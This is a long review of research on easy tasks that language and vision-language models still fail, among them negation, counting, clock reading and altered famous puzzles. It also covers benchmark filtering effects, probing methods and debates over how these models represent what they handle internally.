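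Two newer models have reached Qwen2-VL-72B's level on NegVQA with about a ninth of its parameters. In Cai and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 73.2% and Qwen3VL-8B scored 70.6%. Qwen3VL-2B scored 51.0%, no better than guessing.

Cai and colleagues also tried to help the models through the prompt. They reduced each question to its pattern, such as "Which X is not Y?", and had the model write one sentence of advice for answering questions of that pattern. The advice raised InternVL3-8B's score from 65.1% to 79.1%, but the other two 8B models gained only 3 to 5 points. The models therefore often recognised what was in the picture but misinterpreted the question.

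A simpler instruction told the model to remove the negation, answer the ordinary question, and then choose the other option, but it lowered Qwen3VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%. On a two-choice test, a score that far below chance suggests that the model usually answered the ordinary question and did not switch to the other option.

Models also have difficulty with negation that doesn't use words like "not" or "without". On 1,000 questions that express exclusion or absence in other ways, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a plain prompt and 64.2% with the researchers' advice. A language model generated these questions, so some may be unclear.

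### Scarce data or the wrong measure

Researchers disagree about why CLIP-type models ignore negation. One explanation is that negation rarely appears in their training data, because people seldom mention what a photo doesn't show. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found negation in only about 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. Even in those captions, the "no" often has nothing to do with the picture.

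The results of training on more examples of negation depend heavily on the kind of examples, so scarcity is not the whole problem. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) retrained CLIP on negated captions written from templates. The new model, CoN-CLIP, scored at least 96.5% on every type of negation word in the paper's own test, where the original CLIP scored 65.7% overall. On NegBench, however, it did no better than the original. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gave nearly all negated captions the same embedding, whatever object they excluded. It had learned to detect negation in a caption but not to connect it with the negated object.

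The other explanation blames the similarity measure. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that a single text vector can at best ignore an excluded object and can never penalise it. They consider two pictures that differ only in that one also contains a cat, with vectors such as (1, 0) and (1, 1). Using plain dot products,

score(dog alone) − score(both) = −(cat entry of the second picture) × (cat entry of the query).

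The right picture scores higher only if the query's cat entry is negative. But captions like "a dog without a cat" belong to pictures with no cat, whose cat entry is zero. Training pulls the caption towards these pictures, so the best fit for the query's cat entry is also zero, and the two pictures then get the same score.

The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. CLIP scales every vector to length one, so (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71) while (1, 0) stays the same. A query that ignores the cat then ranks the right picture first, as the middle row of the dog-and-cat table shows. Contrastive training also pushes captions away from the wrong pictures in the batch. If one of these showed a dog and a cat, training would push the query's cat entry below zero. Kim and colleagues reply that such training would mostly teach a general response to "without", because every negated caption of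 this kind contains that word and few mention any particular excluded object. CoN-CLIP's collapsed embeddings support them on this point. But their argument is about what training is likely to teach. It doesn't show that a single vector can't express "dog minus cat", and the vector in the last row of the table does express it.

CLIP's text vectors already contain some of the information needed to handle negation. Alshehri and colleagues split each vector into a part explained by the named objects and a remainder. For "no X", the remainder on its own ranked photos correctly 68% of the time, but the object part outweighed it. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it didn't help. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found a direction for negation in CLIP's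 embeddings and used it to improve how CLIP handles negated queries, without retraining. *Not Just What's There* (2026) found that sentences such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie close together but could be separated.

Neither explanation covers all the failures. "Not" appears constantly in language models' training text, yet they still answer "Madrid", so scarcity can't be the only cause. Models that write their answers don't rank them by cosine similarity, yet their accuracy on NegVQA still drops. For CLIP, the two explanations overlap, because captions rarely contain useful negation and contrastive training on random batches makes little use of the few that do. Kim and Lee's results support changing the training objective. When they trained X-ray models to choose between competing statements, the gap between affirmative and negative prompts was 0.12 AUC smaller on average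 than after contrastive fine-tuning. Their method also added attention layers between image and text, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Repairs that leave the model alone

The most successful remedies of October and November 2026 use a separate program to find the excluded object in the text, then use CLIP only to check whether that object is in the picture, rather than trying to train CLIP to handle negation.

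Kim and colleagues' method scores a picture v as

score = t·v − w p(v),

where t is the query's vector with the excluded object removed, p(v) is a measure of how strongly the picture suggests that object, and w sets the size of the penalty. They tested it on searches where every set of pictures includes some with the excluded object. Average precision, which is higher when the right pictures come first, was 63.2% for an unmodified CLIP model. It rose to 73.2% with an earlier method that only removes the object from the query, and to 82.8% with the penalty.

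Pokhrel and colleagues handle "a kitchen with no toaster" similarly. They match the picture with "a kitchen" and lower the score if there seems to be a toaster. That leaves nothing to match in a caption that only states "no toaster". For such captions they estimate the evidence e for a toaster and use

score = 2c − e,

where c is a reference level between presence and absence. If c is 0.25, strong evidence of 0.30 gives a score of 0.20, and weak evidence of 0.20 gives 0.30. A second version of the method sets the reference by comparing the objects in all four answer options. The table gives accuracy on NegBench's four-choice questions, for OpenAI's CLIP and for an open version trained on the LAION-2B dataset:

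| Starting model and method | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, unmodified | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, retrained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, Pokhrel and colleagues, fixed reference | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP, Pokhrel and colleagues, options compared | 78.7% | 91.5% |
| LAION CLIP, unmodified | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| LAION CLIP, Kim and colleagues | 79.5% | 92.1% |
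| LAION CLIP, Pokhrel and colleagues, fixed reference | 74.6% | 81.4% |
| LAION CLIP, Pokhrel and colleagues, options compared | 82.4% | 93.0% |

On these questions, Pokhrel and colleagues beat Kim and colleagues only when their method has access to the other answer options. The comparison also depends on the number of options, and accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points with six or eight. In picture search, where there are no other options to use, the version with a fixed reference did slightly better than Kim and colleagues' method. With the LAION model, it ranked the right picture for negated COCO captions in the top five 64.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for theirs. Its advantage over retraining nearly disappears in search, where it scored 56.4% with OpenAI's CLIP and the retrained CLIP scored 55.0%.

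These repairs show that CLIP's picture vectors usually contain enough information to tell whether an object is there. For example, Alshehri and colleagues took p, CLIP's evidence that an object X is present, and scored "no X" as 1 − p, which raised accuracy from 11.2% to 88.7%. But people supplied the logic in all three methods, so the results don't show whether better training could have taught it to the model.

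The methods are also mostly limited to objects that are present or absent. For "a skier not looking at the camera", the right picture contains a skier and may well contain a camera, so penalising either one doesn't help. The program would need to use CLIP to judge where the skier is looking, which is harder than detecting a toaster in a kitchen. Even a toaster that is present can produce weak evidence if it is small or half hidden behind a kettle.

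## Which failures faded and which lasted

The studies of counting, geometry and negation used different models, prompts and pictures, so their scores are hard to compare. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, puts 20 kinds of easy task into one test. Kelly and colleagues ran it on 18 models.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Of the families, 79 include pictures and 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). In one picture family, a model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models could not search the web or run code.

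The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. To pass a family of four prompts, a model must answer each prompt correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five passed 85.8% of the families on average, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues define the Family Reliability Gap as the share of families a model solved at least once minus this strict score. The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. But nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once, so the gap is roughly the share of families a model failed under the strict score.

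The exam shows that the best models still make mistakes on questions most people can answer. An original question stayed in the set only if at least three of four raters got it right. But the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' single-answer scores. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each of four variations, and the errors were independent, they would get all four right only 68% of the time.

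### How 98% becomes a lower figure

If a model gets each answer right with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent, the chance of 16 right answers is

0.98^16 ≈ 0.72.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, so by the same formula it should have passed 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%, which means its errors must cluster in certain families.

For example, suppose a model never makes a mistake on 90% of families, and gets each answer right with probability 0.8 on the other 10%. Its average is still 98%, but the share of families it passes is

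0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8^16 ≈ 0.90.

It almost always fails the hard families and never fails the others.

Astra's errors are strongly clustered. It got 2.2% of its answers wrong, and all of those errors were in the 7.6% of families it failed. It therefore got about 29% (2.2/7.6) of the answers in those families wrong, or four or five out of 16. If its errors were independent, a failed family would have just over one wrong answer on average.

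Four wrong answers could mean that Astra missed one variation every time, or that it missed each variation once. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would fix scattered errors, but not a variation that the model always gets wrong.

### Pictures cause most of the errors

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%, according to Rojas.

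Picture prompts make up 58% of the exam's prompts, which partly explains their share of the errors. But if they produced at least 73% of the errors, a model was still at least about twice as likely to go wrong on a picture prompt as on a text prompt.

Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. GPT-5.5 had shown the same weakness on *An Exam for Active Observers*.

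### Newer models on last year's failures

An older set of questions gives a better idea of how fast easy failures fade. In October 2025, students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, wrote questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Santelmo, Wei and colleagues gave 235 of them to 38 models. There were 108 text questions, 43 questions about pictures and 84 requests to draw something. The table compares older and newer models from two developers, all with reasoning switched on where possible:

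| Model | Text questions | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |

The newer model made roughly half as many errors as the older one on text, and a third to a half fewer on pictures. Image generators also improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fulfilled 22.6% of the drawing requests, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Image fulfilled 53.6%, close to the best score of 54.8%. The drawing scores are less certain than the others because another AI model graded the pictures, and it agreed with people on 90.9% of a sample.

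Counting objects in pictures remained hard for every model. The best score was 57%, and many models scored only 30% to 40%. There were just 21 counting questions, so each answer changes a score by nearly five percentage points, but the low scores fit the other evidence on crowded pictures.

### What size and tools changed

Larger models in the same family did not always do better on these questions. Among the Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on text was 63.9% at both 35 and 122 billion parameters and 71.1% at 397 billion. On pictures, all three scored between 47% and 49%. The 122-billion-parameter model was 10 to 14 points worse than the smallest of the three on several kinds of abstract reasoning, though some of that gap may be noise because there were few questions of each kind. Size mattered much more among the smaller Gemma 4 models. From the smallest version to the one with 26 billion parameters,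 accuracy rose from 32.4% to 62.5% on text and from 18.0% to 40.7% on pictures.

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that persist across model sizes by training one model to find questions that another gets wrong. The questioner is given an everyday photo and writes a question about it, which the target model answers. A third model checks that the question is valid and the answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards the questioner for each failure it finds, with a larger reward for new kinds of question.

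The researchers sorted the questions by the skills they required and compared how often three target models failed:

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen3-VL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Reading printed text | 55.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Spotting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Telling what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
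| Separating shadows | 48.4% | 32.5% | 15.1% |

Jain and colleagues attribute the large drops in the lower half of the table to scale. But in the first two of those rows, most of the drop comes between the 7B and 8B models, which are nearly the same size. The 8B model belongs to a newer generation, so better training is a more likely explanation. The range of sizes is also too narrow to show that recognising signs would stay hard for a much larger model.

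The skill labels are also rough. The average question needed about three skills, so a model could fail a "sign" question because it misjudged where the sign was. The model that graded the final results agreed with people on only 75% of its judgements about wrong answers.

Access to tools had mixed effects. When Santelmo and colleagues let 11 models run Python code on the text questions, eight improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained the most, at 9 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 5 points and Qwen3.5-397B lost 2. In the failures the researchers examined, the models often wrote correct code but gave it the wrong input, for example by miscopying the string they were supposed to check.

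### Long tasks and puzzles made trivial

Some tasks are easy at each step but tedious as a whole. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate such tasks at any length. The tasks include counting words in a passage, evaluating logical formulas, solving arithmetic word problems and planning trips.

In the word-counting task, a model had to count how often each word on a list occurred in a passage, and it passed if any of five attempts was correct. With one word and a short passage, all seven models succeeded at least 95% of the time. With six words and a longer passage, OpenAI's o1 still scored 95%, but GPT-4o scored 30% and Gemma 3 27B scored 5%. Two other reasoning models also did poorly, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 35% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scoring zero. When the researchers made the passages more than ten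 times as long, even o1 fell below 40% with three or more words.

Models failed partly because small errors add up over many steps, as in counting a long list. They also overlooked relevant sentences among irrelevant ones, and on logic problems they tried to eliminate options quickly instead of working through the formula. But people would also lose count in a very long passage, so the hardest settings test endurance more than the ability to do easy tasks.

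Malek and colleagues' other test is a better example of models failing at an easy task. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

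They can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would both have zero chameleons, so their difference would be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of them can reach zero in steps of three.

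The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they reused steps from the original solutions.

The researchers checked whether the models could solve the easy problem at all by retelling the same story with fans of three football clubs. Every model did better on problems rewritten this way than on the versions that resembled a famous puzzle. At least some of the errors were therefore prior override, and the reasoning models made them too. The test covered models from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in models from late 2026.

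### Comparing the cases

The next table sets these results beside the earlier cases. A dash means that the studies offer little or no direct evidence.

| Task | Trend | Larger models | Written reasoning | Tools | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | Mostly faded with reasoning | Help on some tasks | Helps a lot | Mixed | Helps |
| Counting items in a list | Limit moved to longer lists | Unclear | Helps a lot | – | Helps |
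| Counting objects in pictures | Lasts in crowded scenes | Unclear | Mixed | Mixed | Helps somewhat |
| Counting altered parts, such as a fifth leg | Lasts, but varies widely by model | – | Helps a little | Zooming barely helps | Helps somewhat |
| Reading clocks | Fading fast | – | Mixed | – | Helps on familiar styles |
| Drawing clocks | Gone in some generators, lasts in others | – | – | A script's drawing helps a lot | Helps if angles enter separately |
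| "Not" in questions | Lasts | Hurt at first, then help | – | – | Helps |
| "No" in image search | Lasts in CLIP | No help | – | A separate object check helps a lot | Helps little in search |
| Famous puzzles made trivial | Lasted into 2025 | – | Doesn't prevent it | – | – |

Written reasoning works best when a model can write out the relevant items, such as the letters of a word, one at a time. With a crowded photo, the model can't list the objects until it has found them. Written reasoning also helps little when the model starts from a remembered solution, as with the chameleons.

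Targeted training helps with many tasks, but often only in a narrow form, as with the models fine-tuned on synthetic clocks.

The effect of scale is the hardest to isolate. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, training data and reasoning at once, so the progress on *Blind-Spots-Bench* can't be credited to any one of these. On some tasks, such as negation, performance also falls and then rises as models grow, so a test on a few sizes can show either a decline or an improvement.

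### What filtered questions can show

Several of these benchmarks keep only questions that some model got wrong, which could make a failure look more persistent than it is. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. Testing to discover faults should focus on areas where faults are likely, while testing to assess reliability should sample the questions users ask, even if it finds fewer new faults.

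The effect is clearest in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any the models could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Because of this filtering, the score was bound to be low and doesn't measure how much GPT-4o knew about the subjects in general. By February 2026 the best models had reached about 40% to 50%, according to Texas A&M University (2026).

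*Humanity's First Exam* has a much weaker filter, since a single wrong answer among 20 from five models was enough for Kelly and colleagues to keep an original question. If every model had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly, it would still get through the filter with probability

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33.

Even this filter can distort scores when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions of one kind. The models never fail 900 of them and get the other 100 right 80% of the time, so they score 98% overall. The filter removes all 900 easy questions and keeps about 99 of the hard ones, and the models score 80% on what is left. Readers can't recover the original 98% unless they know how many questions the filter removed.

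One observed failure can be a poor guide to how often a model fails. GPT-5 was already available when the students collected questions that leading chatbots got wrong, yet it answered 70.6% of the text questions correctly. Some students may have used other models or GPT-5 with less reasoning. But a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time still has a 30% chance of failing when a student tries it once.

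Filtering also affects comparisons between models. *Humanity's First Exam* chose its questions partly by the errors of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models' errors weren't used, so part of their lead could come from the selection. The filter applied to the original questions, so comparing scores on those with scores on the variations would help show how large this effect is.

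The problem is worse when the search adapts to the target model. Jain and colleagues' questioner got wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 32% of its valid questions before training and 48% afterwards. Removing the rewards for variety raised the rate to 67%, because the questioner kept generating "How many ...?" questions. The photos and the target model stayed the same, so these percentages measure how well the questioner finds weak spots, and a better questioner will find more. Against the 8B model, replacing the 3B questioner with a 7B one raised the failure rate from 29% to 39%.

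For the same reason, the mix of errors in a filtered benchmark doesn't reliably show which failures are most common in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting failures that people had shared widely on social media, which favours errors that look absurd. Their finished exam has only three families of questions on ordinary arithmetic. Models may rarely fail such questions now, or the researchers may have written few of them, and we can't tell which from the number of families alone.

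Questions selected because models got them wrong are still good evidence that a failure exists, and rerunning those questions shows whether later models can answer them. To estimate how often models fail a whole kind of task, researchers need questions chosen without regard to the models' answers. Ait Hou and colleagues did this for lists by testing every length from 3 to 15. A benchmark built only from Qwen2.5-32B's failures on common words would have included many lists of eleven words but none of ten.

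## What the failures show about internal representations

Researchers often infer what is missing inside a model directly from its wrong answers. For example, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking, on the 8-puzzle without letting them run code. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models often tried illegal moves, which the paper attributes to brittle internal representations of the board. That may be right, but a model could also represent the board correctly and still choose an illegal move.

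### When a failure shows that information is missing

The inference depends on an unstated premise, that a model with the right information would have succeeded. This is rarely certain, so what matters is how often such a model would fail anyway. By Bayes' rule, a failure changes the odds that the information is missing as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(failure if missing) / P(failure if present).

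Suppose a model is as likely to have the information as to lack it, and would fail 90% of the time without it. If the model would fail only 5% of the time with the information, one failure raises the probability that the information is missing from 50% to about 95%. If it would fail 60% of the time with the information, the probability rises only to 60%.

Researchers can infer more from a failure by ruling out other reasons for it. They can keep the question and change only the difficult detail. For example, the Claude models in BlindTest counted circles almost perfectly once the circles no longer overlapped. Researchers can also vary how the model has to answer. In Garcia's tests, Qwen3-8B's counting score ranged from nearly zero to 88.7% across answer formats, so a low score in one format shows little about what the model represents internally.

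Even with good controls, a model's failure on a task may not show that it lacks the relevant information. Phi-3.5 often misjudged whether two circles overlap, although a probe could read the answer almost perfectly from its vision encoder. The encoder therefore represents overlap, but the language model's later layers might not. To make a useful claim about what a model doesn't represent, researchers have to specify which part of the system lacks the information.

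### Sorting the cases by cause

The table gives the most likely cause of each of the main failures:

| Failure | Most likely cause | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters in a word | Computation, perhaps some readout | Probes recover counts for new words, and spelling the word out helps | Moderate |
| Miscounting a short list | Readout and prior override, in a mix that varies by model | Probes and ablation | Moderate, from small open models |
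| Miscounting stones on a Go board | Computation or readout | A probe finds nearly every stone | Strong against encoding failure |
| Missing objects in a crowded photo | Encoding | Models leave many objects untagged | Weak |
| Miscounting a heptagon's sides | Encoding | Its vectors resemble those of other polygons | Weak |
| Seeing four legs on a five-legged dog | Prior override | Probes count the legs correctly | Fairly strong, but not from the closed models that failed |
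| Drawing every clock at 10:10 | Prior override | One generator drew other times once it had a drawing to copy | Strong for that generator |
| "Madrid" as *not* the capital of Spain | Prior override | Models repeat the answer to the ordinary question | Strong |
| Ignoring "no" in image search | Encoding of the text | "A dog" and "no dog" rank photos almost identically | Moderate, since traces of the "no" remain |
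| Reusing the solution to a famous puzzle | Prior override | Models do better when the same problem has a new story | Strong |

The evidence for encoding failures is weakest partly because it is hard to prove that a model lacks a piece of information. If a probe doesn't find the information, it may be missing, but the probe may also be too simple or trained on too few examples.

The same wrong answer can have any of the four causes. Suppose a model finds two r's in "strawberry", and its tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry":

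- In an encoding failure, the vectors show that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two. A probe for the number of r's in that token would fail.
- In a computation failure, the counts for all three tokens are there, but no layer adds them up. Spelling the word out should help.
- In a readout failure, the total of three is available in a middle layer but loses out at the end. Removing the component that interferes should make the model answer three.
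- In a prior override, the model answers two for most words. It should still answer two if someone adds a fourth r.

Similarly, the two Llama models Venkatesh tested both miscounted apples, but removing a late block brought only the larger one close to the right answers.

### What a probe can establish

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the vectors contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the matching control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "river" might always count as a verb. The language model can't have learned these labels, and the probe has to memorise them. The measure is

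selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe used the relevant structure. It doesn't show that the information is absent.

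A high score on the control task can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to get the labels from the language model itself. This method scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The control score was probably high because the vectors identify each word, which is enough to look up any fixed label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the vectors, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of training data.

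For counting, a more serious risk is that the probe detects something that only correlates with the count. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem. Its probes predicted which vectors from a written chain of thought would lead to the right answer when copied into a run without a chain of thought. Vectors from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

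That check would not have worked for Venkatesh's lists, because all prompts of the same length had the same number of apples, which left nothing to shuffle.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes to match, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks. If the output doesn't change, the result is less conclusive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information, because a newly trained probe might still find it along another direction.

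### A scale with a last mark

Most of the list-counting probes covered only 3 to 15 items. They could be very accurate within that range, but their accuracy shows only that the vectors distinguish 13 quantities. A general representation of number would also have to work for longer lists. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe for 3 to 10 items gave an answer of about ten for all longer lists, which suggests that the vectors represent number only over a limited range.

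But the limit could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose each extra item turns the model's vector by 18 degrees around a circle. The best linear probe for counts from 3 to 10 is then off by at most 0.2 within that range, but it gives 10.2 for both 11 and 12 items and 8.2 for 15. The model could still tell 11, 12 and 15 apart, because their vectors differ. Its scale would still be limited, however, because the vector repeats every 20 items, which makes 21 look the same as 1.

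A stricter test would be to train a probe on lists of apples and apply it to lists of pencils, or to objects in pictures. If the probe still worked, the model would have some common code for quantity, which success on longer lists of apples wouldn't show.

### Competence and performance

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics, to comparisons between people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. For example, someone who loses track of a very long sentence may still know all the grammar in it. Firestone argued that researchers should put people and machines under comparable constraints before they treat a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability.

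In *An Exam for Active Observers*, people could look back at the picture but a model's encoder could not. Letting Claude Fable 5 inspect the pictures with programs closed about half of the gap between its score and the human score.

One objection to the distinction is that it can excuse any failure, so anyone who blames a failure on a constraint should show that the model succeeds once the constraint is removed. The distinction is also unclear in a neural network. If a model's output head can't read a count, we could call that an obstacle to performance, but the model learned its output head in the same training as everything else.

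The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* draws a harsher conclusion from simple tasks, including a sliding puzzle, that models such as GPT-4.5 and o3-mini failed. It says that training on these tasks would certainly fix the failures, but argues that the models' other training should already have been enough. On this view, the models lack the ability to generalise, and teaching them each task separately doesn't supply it. This is a fair challenge, but a collection of surprising failures can't show how often training does generalise.

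### How a puzzle model learns the hard cases and not the easy ones

A small experiment shows how such a gap can arise. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on the 15 puzzle, the four-by-four version of the 8-puzzle. The model's 17 tokens were the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. Each training sentence gave a random starting board in 16 tokens, then the tile to move at each step, then the full stop when the puzzle was solved. An ordinary algorithm generated a million of these solutions for the model to imitate.

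The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. The model can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion boards.

But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

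Bhatia's explanation is that easy boards are rare among random ones. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would contain 0.3 on average. A person normally learns the easy boards first, but this model had practically no easy starting boards to learn from.

Yet every training solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. The model usually finishes correctly from there when it has made all the earlier moves itself, but it fails when the same board comes at the start. A model that chose every move from a general representation of the current board alone would make the same move in both cases, so the failure is good evidence that this model doesn't work that way. It might still represent the board correctly in its vectors but also rely on how many moves have come before.

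### Right answers from a disorganised network

A model can fail a task despite having the relevant representation, or succeed with a poor one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". They are fractured because the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other.

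Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network draws each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. They took a network that draws a skull and trained a second one, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to produce the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

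Since the only input is a position, the researchers could also display each neuron's activity as a picture. The skull's left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network and persists through the layers, but appears only at the output of the trained network. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network just distorted the picture.

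Kumar and colleagues see signs of the same problem in large models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but it answered ten each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

These examples have simpler explanations. GPT-3 could use one mechanism for all addition but extract the numbers less reliably from some sentences, and the error with the ape could be a prior override. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the birds. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training data can hide a fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the models.

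Another objection is that a network trained on one skull can't be expected to learn that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many examples might lead a network to unify its representation, but they doubt that this happens reliably.

Later experiments give some evidence that organisation matters. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the function y = |x| as an example. A hand-built network can compute it as

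y = k (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If training on positive x alone raises the slope to 1.1 by changing k, the slope for negative x changes with it, so the function stays symmetric. Training back to a slope of 1 restores both sides. In a network that learned the two sides separately, the same training can damage the side it doesn't cover. Lehman and Stanley repeated such cycles with this function and with Picbreeder pictures, and the unified networks forgot much less. The advantage depends on the new task fitting the old structure. If only the right side really changes, shared weights will spread the change to the wrong side.

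Standard training can also produce more orderly networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for internal activity that a second network can't easily compress. With the penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps. Kenneth Stanley co-wrote all three papers. They directly compare only small networks, so we don't know how much of this applies to large language models.

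### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) also question whether success requires a good representation, but they test what a model learns next instead of inspecting its neurons. They point out that if an ordinary probe can decode several descriptions of a situation from a model, it can't show which one the model uses.

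Their method fine-tunes a model on many small datasets in which the labels depend only on the true state, such as the current board in a game. It then measures how the model extends these labels to new inputs:

- respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

A model organised around the state should score high on both measures. Bhatia's puzzle model treats the same board differently depending on how the board arose, which is the kind of inconsistency the first measure detects.

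In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between planet and sun, which follows Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

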